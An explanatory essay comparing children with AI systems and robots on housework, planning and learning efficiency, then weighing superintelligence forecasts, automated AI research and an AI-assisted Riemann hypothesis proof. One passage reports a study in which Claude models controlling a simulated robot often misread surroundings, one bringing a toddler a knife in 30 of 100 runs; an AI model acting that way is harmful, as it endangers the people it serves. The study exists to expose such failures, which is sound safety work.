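A robot working in a home may be controlled by people elsewhere. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter had a humanoid robot clean an apartment while people a few miles away controlled its movements. The company, Tau, is open about this and offers cheap cleaning to collect data for training robots. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, found no evidence of a robot that could work unattended for long periods across a broad range of tasks.

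### LeCun's explanation

LeCun thinks robots struggle because developers have concentrated on language. According to Dina, LeCun argued in his Paris speech that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He usually estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about two million bytes a second through the eyes. The total is roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is loose, because much of what a child sees is repetitive and blind children learn to do housework too. But text leaves out a lot that a robot needs to know, such as how a plate moves when someone nudges it.

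He proposes learning a world model from video, using a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). A JEPA predicts a compressed description of the next image instead of every pixel. In a video of a sink, that description would ideally include the plate's position and leave out the soap bubbles, since nobody can predict where each one will go.

To plan, a robot would go through these steps:

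1. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, *z*.
2. The encoder does the same to a picture of the finished job, giving *z*_goal.
3. A predictor takes *z* and a possible action, and estimates the *z* that would follow.
4. The system tries many possible actions and looks for those that minimise the distance |*z*_predicted − *z*_goal|.
5. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and starts again.

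This is the planning method LeCun described in Zürich, with distance from the goal picture as the quantity to minimize. If the encoder gave every image the same numbers, the predictor would always be right but the system would be useless, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

Mahmoud Assran, Adrien Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested the approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a system they trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. In two laboratories it had no data from, it used a robot arm to pick up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. It needed about 16 seconds to choose each action, compared with four minutes for a planner that generated video.

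That is a good result for so little robot data, but loading a dishwasher is much harder. The researchers also broke the task into steps for the system, giving it separate pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to come up with its own pictures of each stage, which is the hierarchical planning LeCun calls an open problem.

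The BEHAVIOR results partly support LeCun. The second- and third-placed entries used world action models, which learn to predict future images as well as robot movements. One of these, by He and colleagues, was built on Cosmos 3, a large model trained extensively on video and other data. However, it doesn't plan as LeCun proposes, because it generates five possible movements and combines them or picks the most typical, without scoring where each would lead. The team also cites experiments on a related system, Fast-WAM, in which leaving out video during training hurt performance more than not predicting future images while the robot was working. Learning from video seems to help robots even when they don't use what they learned to predict the results of their actions.

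### Is more data closing the gap?

Many roboticists expect general models and more robot data to be enough. The winning score in BEHAVIOR roughly quadrupled in a year. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% would also support this view if it holds up, because the company says the two versions differed only in whether they had trained on its human-behaviour data.

General models can also do some robot tasks without being built for robots. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, GPT-6 Astra set goals for a simpler controller on 14 BEHAVIOR tasks. It averaged 0.64 on a scale that gives credit for partly finished jobs, while a trained robot model averaged 0.11. The team had chosen tasks on which the robot model did poorly, which exaggerates the difference.

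In another study, He et al. used Astra on all 100 tasks, with one attempt each. They report that it completed 37%, not far behind the specialised systems at the top of the official ranking. But preparing for and doing each task took an average of 70 million tokens and more than 400 minutes. The simulator can pause while a model works out its next move, whereas oil in a real pan would keep heating.

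A model that behaves sensibly in conversation can be dangerous when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then with each model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. As controllers, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so that rate isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

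The recent gains are strong evidence that robots are getting better at chores they have trained for, but weaker evidence against LeCun's claim, because his ten-year-old can do a chore the first time someone asks. BEHAVIOR provides about 20 hours of demonstrations for each task. A robot would have to do a new chore in a new home, with no demonstrations of that chore, to counter his claim, and Figure's test didn't cover this.

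### What children aged six to ten do

Data on how well children do housework is hard to find, because researchers usually ask parents which chores a child does and how often, without checking the results. There seems to be no study of how often ten-year-olds can load a dishwasher correctly in an unfamiliar house.

There is good evidence that many children can do real household work by age ten. In 1975, Barbara Rogoff and colleagues examined descriptions of 50 cultures and found that adults commonly began giving children responsibilities such as doing chores and looking after animals and younger siblings between ages five and seven. In a 2009 paper, the anthropologists Elinor Ochs and Carolina Izquierdo described a six-year-old Matsigenka girl in the Peruvian Amazon who joined another family on a trip to gather leaves. Without being asked, she swept the sleeping mats, and she caught, cleaned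 and cooked shellfish for the group.

The children they studied in Los Angeles did much less. None routinely did chores without being told, and some refused even when told. Lucía Alcalá, Rogoff and colleagues found a similar contrast within Mexico in 2014. Mothers in a community with indigenous roots often said that their six-to-eight-year-olds started complex household work on their own initiative, while mothers in a more cosmopolitan community rarely did. The difference probably depends more on what families expect than on what children can do.

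The Children's Cooking Task, which Mathilde Chevignard and colleagues developed to assess children with brain injuries, may come closest to a direct test of unaided work. A child of eight or older follows written recipes in a real kitchen while an examiner records mistakes, such as missing a step or losing track of the goal. This tests whether a child can keep their place in a plan, which the general models did badly at on RoboBench. But the recipe supplies the steps, so the task doesn't show whether the child could have worked them out.

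LeCun's claim about what a ten-year-old can do is therefore believable, but nobody has measured how often ten-year-olds succeed at these jobs. Under Figure's rules, a child who put away 14 toys but missed one under the sofa would have failed.

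## Is the comparison with children fair?

Most of the evidence so far comes from giving children one task and machines another. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), apparently the largest direct comparison, used the same questions for 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 and 22 models that take in pictures as well as text. Of the children, 1,020 lived in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. The six tasks covered vocabulary, sentences, maths, the beliefs and feelings of story characters, completing patterns, and mental rotation, which means telling a turned copy of a shape from its mirror image.

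The models did well on vocabulary, sentences and maths. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every maths question right in the item-by-item comparison. But all the models were near chance on mental rotation, and even the best struggled with patterns.

The children hadn't all answered the same questions, because the software gave each child ones near their own level to avoid boredom and frustration. Tan and colleagues filled the gaps with a standard formula for the chance of a correct answer:

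*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)),

where *θ* is the child's ability and *δ* is the question's difficulty. A child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance, before an allowance for lucky guesses.

Two learners with the same score can make quite different mistakes, so the researchers compared errors too. They ran each model at least ten times on every question and set the spread of its answers beside the spread among children of similar ability. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

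*D* = Σ *d* ln(*d*/*m*),

where *d* is the share of children who choose an answer, *m* is the share of the model's runs that do, and the sum is over the possible answers. Suppose 60% of children choose the right answer, 30% a tempting wrong one and 10% an odd one. A model with the same percentages gets a *D* of 0. A model that is also right 60% of the time but swaps the two wrong answers gets 0.22.

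In maths, sentences and stories, the largest models' errors were most like those of abler children, and the smallest models' errors were most like those of less able children, who were often younger. There was no such order in vocabulary or patterns. Ten runs is a small number for this measure, because a model that would choose the odd answer 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never choosing it, and *D* then jumps to about 2.4.

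Children and models also had trouble with different questions. In maths, children had most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. Giving a model a "mental age" would therefore be misleading, because a model that matched the average score of eight-year-olds might fail questions that most eight-year-olds find easy.

LEVANTE-bench doesn't test planning or goal-setting, since every question comes with a short list of possible answers. Nobody seems to have published results for the newer models that have replaced the commercial ones it used.

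### The missing study

There seems to be no published study in which children and current leading models do the same planning or goal-setting task. In *Exploring Exploration* (2020), Kosoy, Collins and colleagues had already proposed putting children and learning programs in the same virtual world, and they had two experiments under way.

The closest match is an experiment with the survival game Crafter. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and agents explored the game, and reports preliminary evidence that children may explore better when they talk to themselves, especially when they say their goals aloud. But the experiment measured exploration, and the study came out well before the best agents of late 2026.

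*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent can behave like a child of a given age, using tasks modelled on the WISC, a widely used intelligence test for children. Telling an agent what age to act wasn't enough, because it still performed at its full ability.

### What changes when a test becomes text

In the Sally–Anne test, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble, and children under about four tend to choose the box. In *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, Dhole (2026) turned this and 18 other child tests into multiple-choice questions, and considers most of these written versions trivial for leading models. The written Sally–Anne question states that Sally left and that Anne moved the marble, so a model doesn't have to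 detect either event.

Models look much worse when the test uses pictures. *BabyVision* (2026) covers skills that need little language, such as telling similar images apart. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate scores from its pilot:

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20% |
| Three-year-olds | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45% |
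| Six-year-olds | 65% |
| Twelve-year-olds | 88% |

*BabyVision* reports scores of 49.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 94.1 for adults on its full set of 388 questions. The models it tested are about a year old, so current ones would probably score higher. In *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found a large gap. Five-year-olds scored 96%, while the best small model they trained for the task scored 52%. However, a small model's score is weak evidence about the leading models.

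Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has seen both effects on the same puzzles. Her group used an easier benchmark based on the first ARC, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. Models did far better when the grids were given as text, with a number for each colour, than when they were given as images. With images, they sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. The text version also gave them a shortcut. Gemini based one of its rules on the numerical properties of the colour codes, which a person looking at colours would never see.

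Text can be unfair to children as well, since a seven-year-old who reads slowly might fail a written puzzle they could solve with blocks. The fair format depends on the claim. For a claim about planning, children and AI systems should each get the problem in the form they can take in most easily. For a claim about housework, a robot that can't find the plate should count as failing, because seeing is part of the job.

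### Has the model seen the questions before?

Dhole notes that books and websites discuss the Sally–Anne test at length. LEVANTE's questions are on GitHub, where developers could have collected them as training data. A model might have been trained on the exact question, or on enough similar ones to piece together the answer, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". Tan and colleagues don't consider this a critical problem, because they were mainly interested in patterns rather than absolute scores. But memorised answers would distort the patterns too, since a model makes no revealing mistakes on a question it has memorised. Memorisation can't explain the near-chance results on mental rotation.

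One way to check is to change a familiar problem in a way that shouldn't matter. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis used puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then made up new alphabets by reordering some letters or using symbols instead. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models of the time did substantially worse.

Corrêa and colleagues ran a similar check on newer models by disguising the names in newly written planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the disguised names but remained competitive with the best classical planners. This result is better evidence of planning than a high score on any published child test. Practice can also give children an unfair advantage, so a researcher who gives them a puzzle should ask whether they have a similar one at home.

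### Adult stand-ins, parents and harnesses

Many comparisons between humans and AI leave children out. METR timed professionals, the potion study used university students, and ARC-AGI-3 has no separate scores for children. Adults are poor substitutes because children do worse than adults on some tasks and better on others. Adults plan further ahead than seven-year-olds, so a system that loses to adults at planning might still beat the children. But preschoolers can do better than adults on tasks with an unusual rule, so outperforming adults on those tasks doesn't show that a system would outperform a four-year-old.

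It is harder to give children and AI systems equal help. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that tools, memory aids and instructions can substantially change how an AI system appears on a psychological test. Before the main LEVANTE comparison, Tan and colleagues tried different prompts on small models, and one model's vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84%. Asking for an expert's answer helped raise another model's score on patterns by 13 points but lowered a smaller version's score by 20.

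Children get help over years from parents, teachers and other children. In the interview *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell said human generality comes more from "our social embedding" than from individual intelligence. A child working alone still uses counting, words and habits learned from other people.

Researchers can make the comparison fairer by controlling how much help the children and the AI systems get during the test. Removing all help would not make it fair, because a model can't act at all without a harness.

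### How much has a four-year-old seen?

LeCun's comparison of the data a child takes in through the eyes with the text used to train a chatbot has changed a lot since 2024. Every version starts with the same 16,000 waking hours, or 57.6 million seconds. In 2024, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second, for a total of about 10^15 bytes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces the calculation behind that rate, which multiplies two eyes by a million nerve fibres per eye and ten bytes a second per fibre. LeCun estimated the training text at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, so by his figures the child had taken in about 50 times as much data.

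By summer 2026, LeCun no longer estimated that a child takes in more data than a language model is trained on. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his figure as about 10^14 bytes for each. He had cut his estimate of the child's visual data rate to a tenth and raised his estimate of the model's training text fivefold.

Biology supports the lower visual rate. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe recordings from guinea pig retinas that other researchers scaled up to the human eye, with a result of about 10^7 bits a second. At eight bits to a byte, two eyes would take in 2.5 million bytes a second. The answer also depends on where along the path from the senses to behaviour someone measures:

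| What the rate covers | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| All the senses | 10^9 | 7 × 10^15 bytes |
| Vision, LeCun in 2024 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes |
| Vision, scaled up from guinea pigs | 2 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^14 bytes |
| Vision, LeCun's later rate | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes |
| Information that people act on | 10 | 7 × 10^7 bytes |

The first and last rates come from a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the last rate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, it counts which key someone presses but not how hard. At that rate, the four-year-old's total would fit into about 140 novels. This figure probably errs the other way, by being too low. Xie and Alanwar cite an objection that the rate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which a child relies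 on to carry a wet glass. The rate also measures how fast people act on information, which may be very different from how much they learn.

Raw bytes aren't a shared unit for comparing what children and AI systems take in. Xie and Alanwar point out that the word "car" takes up a few bytes and a photograph of a car a few hundred thousand. The word conveys its meaning only because the listener already knows what a car is. A child who looks at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in about seven billion bytes and learns almost nothing from most of them.

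In the post that Le reproduces, LeCun replies that this kind of learning needs redundancy. A system that learns by predicting the next image can succeed only if the next image resembles the earlier ones. This is a good argument that repetitive video can be useful, but it doesn't justify counting every repeated byte as new information.

Children also don't need all that visual data to learn language. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) notes that blind children learn it "largely without issue", although researchers have linked faster learning to seeing what words refer to. Xie and Alanwar add that people born blind largely agree with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals, and differ most on colour. LeCun's estimate also cannot show how much video a robot would need before it could load a dishwasher.

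### What a learner can do, and what it took

Children need far less experience than AI systems do, though this is a separate question from how well each performs now. By age 20, a person has heard or read between 30 million and 400 million words, according to Xie and Alanwar. A large language model trains on 1,000 to 100,000 times as much.

Some researchers train models on amounts of language closer to a child's. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos of individual children's lives between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar but less at word meaning and knowledge of the world. The transcripts leave out what the child was looking at and holding, which may be where much of that knowledge comes from. Dhole tested two small models, one trained on ten times as much text as the other, and they averaged 54% and 52% on the written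 child tests. Each task had only 11 questions, so results on single tasks are unreliable. On one task, the model trained on less text got nine right and the other got two.

A model's present abilities are real even though it took so much text to produce them. A parent who asks an agent for a sign-up page cares whether the page works, not how much text the agent was trained on. Learning efficiency matters more when a task is unlike anything in the training data, because the system then has to learn from what it encounters during the task.

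Even then, an AI system that learned inefficiently in training can learn new tasks quickly afterwards. GPT-6 Astra trained on far more text than anyone could read, yet it learned most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than a typical adult. Anyone who claims that AI "learns less efficiently than a child" should therefore specify whether they mean the original training or learning a new task. Mitchell told Riley that having a body certainly makes learning more efficient, but she is agnostic about whether intelligence requires one.

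### Borrowing from the study of infants and animals

Psychologists who study babies and animals can't rely on asking them what they were thinking, and have often misread their behaviour. In Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a written version of a 2025 conference talk, she draws six principles from their experience:

1. watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things;
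2. doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments to test the alternatives;
3. vary the questions to see whether the ability holds up;
4. find out how the system gets its answers;
5. separate lacking an ability from being unable to show it;
6. study the failures and publish negative results.

Her example of a control experiment involves Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

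Research on infants shows how long it can take to test an explanation. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. Critics noticed in 2012 that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top in the helpful scenes. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, the babies showed no preference. The first study's lead author disputed the critics' explanation with new experiments in 2015, but in 2024 a much larger repeat of the original experiment in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely challenge one another's explanations in this way.

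The fifth principle is meant to prevent babies and machines from being failed unfairly. Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers argued that the babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. Some of Mitchell's models had a similar problem, because they stated the right rule but then misjudged the grid.

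Correct answers can also mislead, because a score alone doesn't show whether the solver found the intended rule. When models produced a correct grid in the text version of her puzzles, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

### A test for seven-year-olds and agents

A fair test of independent planning could use a simple game about preparing a picnic. The player gets a one-sentence goal, to have everything on the blanket when the bear arrives. The blanket is in a locked shed, the key is across a stream, and the player's cart holds two things. Ants carry off any food left on the grass. The player rings a bell to finish and finds out only then whether the picnic is ready.

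Children would hear the rules and practise on a tablet until they could use the controls. Agents would get the same practice, with an exact written description of the screen after every move. A program would generate new puzzles with different objects and rules, so that nobody could have memorised them, and find the shortest solution to each. The obvious moves would work in half of the puzzles, while in the rest one of them would get in the way later, as in the harder Tower of London problems.

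Each player would do puzzles with three levels of help:

| What the player gets | What the player still has to do |
|---|---|
| The goal only | Find the jobs, put them in order and carry them out |
| The goal and a jumbled list of jobs | Put the jobs in order and carry them out |
| Every move in turn | Follow instructions and use the controls |

The adult beside the child wouldn't know the solution, to guard against unintended cues (the Clever Hans problem), and could say only "keep going". The agent's harness would send the same message. Children could set out picture cards as reminders, and agents could keep their notes and reasoning. Agents wouldn't be allowed to write programs in the main comparison, because a short search program might solve the puzzle for them, but a separate set of runs could allow it.

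With 100 children, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A hundred runs of one model are more like one child trying a hundred puzzles, so the test would need several models. Researchers would count every failure by the children and the models, and record the first wrong move, the wasted moves and any bell rung too early.

The best models would probably beat most seven-year-olds at this game, given how well they do on planning puzzles. If agents instead matched the children when they were given every move but did worse when they were given only the goal, that would be strong evidence that seven-year-olds plan better on their own. If agents did worse in both cases, the most likely explanation would be that they had trouble with the game itself.

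## What does the gap say about near-term superintelligence?

Some people who think superintelligence is a long way off argue from what children can do and machines can't. Laid out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Children have a certain ability.
2. AI systems lack it.
3. Superintelligence requires it.
4. AI systems won't get it soon.

If all four are true of the same ability, superintelligence isn't near. LeCun comes close to this argument when he goes from a ten-year-old's chores to the conclusion that language models won't lead to real intelligence. But it is easy to switch abilities halfway through without noticing. Robots that fail in unfamiliar kitchens support premise 2 for physical action, whereas premise 3 is easiest to believe about planning. Here is how the premises fare when each ability has to pass all four:

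| Ability | Children have it | AI lacks it | Superintelligence requires it | AI won't get it soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Partly, and they improve into their teens | No, if the rules are stated | Yes | No |
| Task decomposition | For familiar jobs | Only partly | Yes | Doubtful |
| Goal inference | Yes, at home | Not in games, unclear with people | Yes | Doubtful |
| Choosing goals freely | Yes, by four or five | Only partly | Disputed | Unknown |
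| Physical action | Yes, by about ten | Yes, in unfamiliar homes | Depends on the definition | Unknown |

No row of the table has a plain "yes" in every column. For planning and task decomposition, the problem is premise 2, because the best models write longer plans than any child could and can divide up very large programming jobs. A sceptic could narrow the claim to work that no program can score, such as judging philosophical arguments, where models did worse than people in METR's tests. But premise 1 would then fail, because few ten-year-olds could do that work either.

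Models can now infer the hidden goal of a game, but hardly anyone has measured how well models or children work out what a particular person wants. A superintelligence would certainly need to do this, just as a lawyer needs to understand clients as well as the law.

Premise 3 is hard to judge for the free choice of goals. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, 2026) discusses the usual definition of superintelligence, Nick Bostrom's, which is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system could meet that definition while working only on problems people gave it. It would have to choose projects well when asked, since picking a worthwhile project is a large part of a scientist's job, but it wouldn't need a child's urge to start things unasked.

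AI's clearest gap is in physical action, where the argument about near-term superintelligence depends on whether housework counts as a "domain of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that gripping with five fingers also takes intelligence, and that any list of the skills that make up general intelligence is partly arbitrary.

Premise 4 has a poor record. In March 2026, a sceptic could have said that the ability AI lacked was working out an unstated goal, but by November a model had a perfect score on the video-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Robots might improve as quickly, but a video-game score doesn't show that they will.

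### Forecasts of different things

Public statements about the timing of superintelligence often refer to a different milestone. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target rather than a forecast, and it covers only one profession.

In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about a much broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median forecasts of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming the milestone comes this century.

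OpenAI's date and the panel's could both be right. The panel's milestone covers every occupation, so the last one AI masters sets the date. AI might run a research laboratory 20 years before it matches good wedding planners. The panel's date also assumes that the milestone will be reached this century. Someone who sees an 80% chance of that, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, is giving only a 40% chance by 2050. Superintelligence is also a different milestone. It is harder in that AI must far exceed the best humans rather than the 90th percentile, but easier in that it must do so in nearly all cognitive work rather than all of it.

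The heads of the two leading American AI labs both support a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed mandatory risk assessments, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. On 30 November, according to The Next Web, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Both proposals are evidence that the people running these companies take rapid progress seriously, though neither is a prediction. However, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture",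 meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most were too low. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he too guessed low on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. He predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

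Forecasters also underestimated how soon the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics until AI helped to prove it in November, would be solved. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that this figure was somewhat stale, because many of them don't update their predictions often. Claude did no better, putting the chance of a proof within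 40 days at 0.05%.

Forecasters can be right to give an event a 10% chance even if it happens, but repeated misses in the same direction are a reason to expect milestones sooner than the panel does. The misses don't show how many years sooner, because Todd scored short-range forecasts, and underestimating progress on a maths benchmark over 18 months is weak evidence about when the last of several hundred occupations will be automated. His results also give a mild reason to expect OpenAI's automated researcher later than March 2028.

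### Automating AI research

AI might also reach superintelligence without the abilities it most obviously lacks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, observed that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could therefore design better machines, which could design even better ones.

The current version of the idea starts with something less powerful, an AI system that can do AI research. It would propose an experiment, write the code, train a model and study the results, and the improved model would do the next round. Because all of this happens on computers, a system could repeat the loop many times without being able to pick up a wet glass or ever wanting to build a fort out of chairs. If it became good enough, it might then work out how to control a robot. Housework would be one of the last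 things AI learned, and not learning it sooner would not have delayed the research. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is aimed at this loop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thinks the Riemann proof brings superintelligence closer. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", which he takes to include "make AI better at making AI".

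That is true of some of the work, such as making a model predict text better, but not of choosing research directions, which OpenAI left almost entirely to people. There is some evidence that models' judgement is improving too. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, although people had set the eight research problems.

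Suppose AI never learns to choose research directions. How much would that slow the loop? If people keep doing a share *f* of the work at their old speed, and AI does the rest *s* times faster, research as a whole goes

*S* = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For a few invented values, it gives:

| Share people still do | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest 100 times faster |
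|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times faster overall | 16.8 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times |

In the bottom row, a tenfold improvement in the AI hardly helps, because most of the time is spent on work that humans still do. Even so, a speed-up of 3.9 would fit ten years of research into about two and a half. The same formula applies to anything else that stays slow, such as a training run that needs three months on the available chips. A missing ability could therefore limit how much the loop speeds up research without preventing the loop. The limit depends on how much of research the ability accounts for, and nobody has a good estimate of that share.

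The formula also assumes that people and AI can divide the work neatly. They may not be able to if the hard part of research is inventing a new concept, or learning over months which of your ideas are bad. An agent's notes can preserve what it has learned, but the island agents' notes also preserved their mistakes. AI has come closest to this kind of work in mathematics.

### Who found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

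Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, extended to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that this function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2, apart from some zeros that are easy to describe. If true, this would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. For *x* above a few thousand, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* would never be wrong by more than (√*x* ln *x*)/8π. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

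Claude worked on the problem at least twice in 2026, with very different amounts of help. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked it for a proof and then did little except encourage it. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 sub-agents to vet its approaches. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove are in the right place. Anthropic calls this an unintended by-product of the request.

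The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis. Even a share of 100% wouldn't be enough, because there are infinitely many zeros and a few could be in the wrong place without lowering the percentage. Similarly, perfect squares make up 0% of all whole numbers in the long run, although there are infinitely many of them.

After finding the by-product theorem, Claude had sub-agents look for errors and counterexamples and prove it again from scratch, and it downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. According to Anthropic, it then volunteered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Nobody had asked for this theorem, but Claude came across it while working on an assigned goal and recognised that it was worth finishing, which is a small but real choice of goal.

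Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, led the successful attempt and announced the proof on 20 November. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had secretly planned since his student days to work on this problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful. The timeline in his statement runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

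He also chose the approach, which comes from an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Proving that version comes down to showing that certain equations don't have too many solutions. Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, just as (*x* − 3)^*m* has a zero repeated *m* times at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution accounts for *m* of them, there can be at most *d*/*m* solutions.

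To check for repeated zeros you differentiate, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge started from a simplified "toy" problem where two different ideas worked together, and he guided the work toward a similar situation in the real problem. This led him and Claude to consider theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift imitating a repeated zero. Claude suggested chaining together √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

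| | August attempt | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | A member of staff | Alpöge |
| Who chose the approach | Claude | Alpöge, with Claude taking over towards the end |
| Who checked the work | Claude's sub-agents, two mathematicians and a proof checker | Proof checkers and independent reviewers |
| Outcome | A smaller theorem | The hypothesis and a generalisation |

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone. The August attempt fits his conclusion but doesn't establish it, because OpenAI's October result came between the August and November attempts, the model may have changed, and nobody ran the November work without Alpöge. The account of who did what also comes from Alpöge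 himself, who works for the company that makes Claude. Still, his account is detailed, and the parts he describes as his own are exactly those a sceptic would expect a person to supply.

It is not yet clear whether anyone invented a new concept. Before the proof, Tao had said that mathematicians value such problems partly because solving them seems to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Marcus wrote two days after the announcement that he had heard of no new techniques, but Alpöge's statement describes at least one combination of ideas that he considers new. Mathematicians may need months to settle this. Alpöge released no paper, only 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library said they had "full confidence" in the proof. But Kevin Buzzard,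 a mathematician who works with Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).

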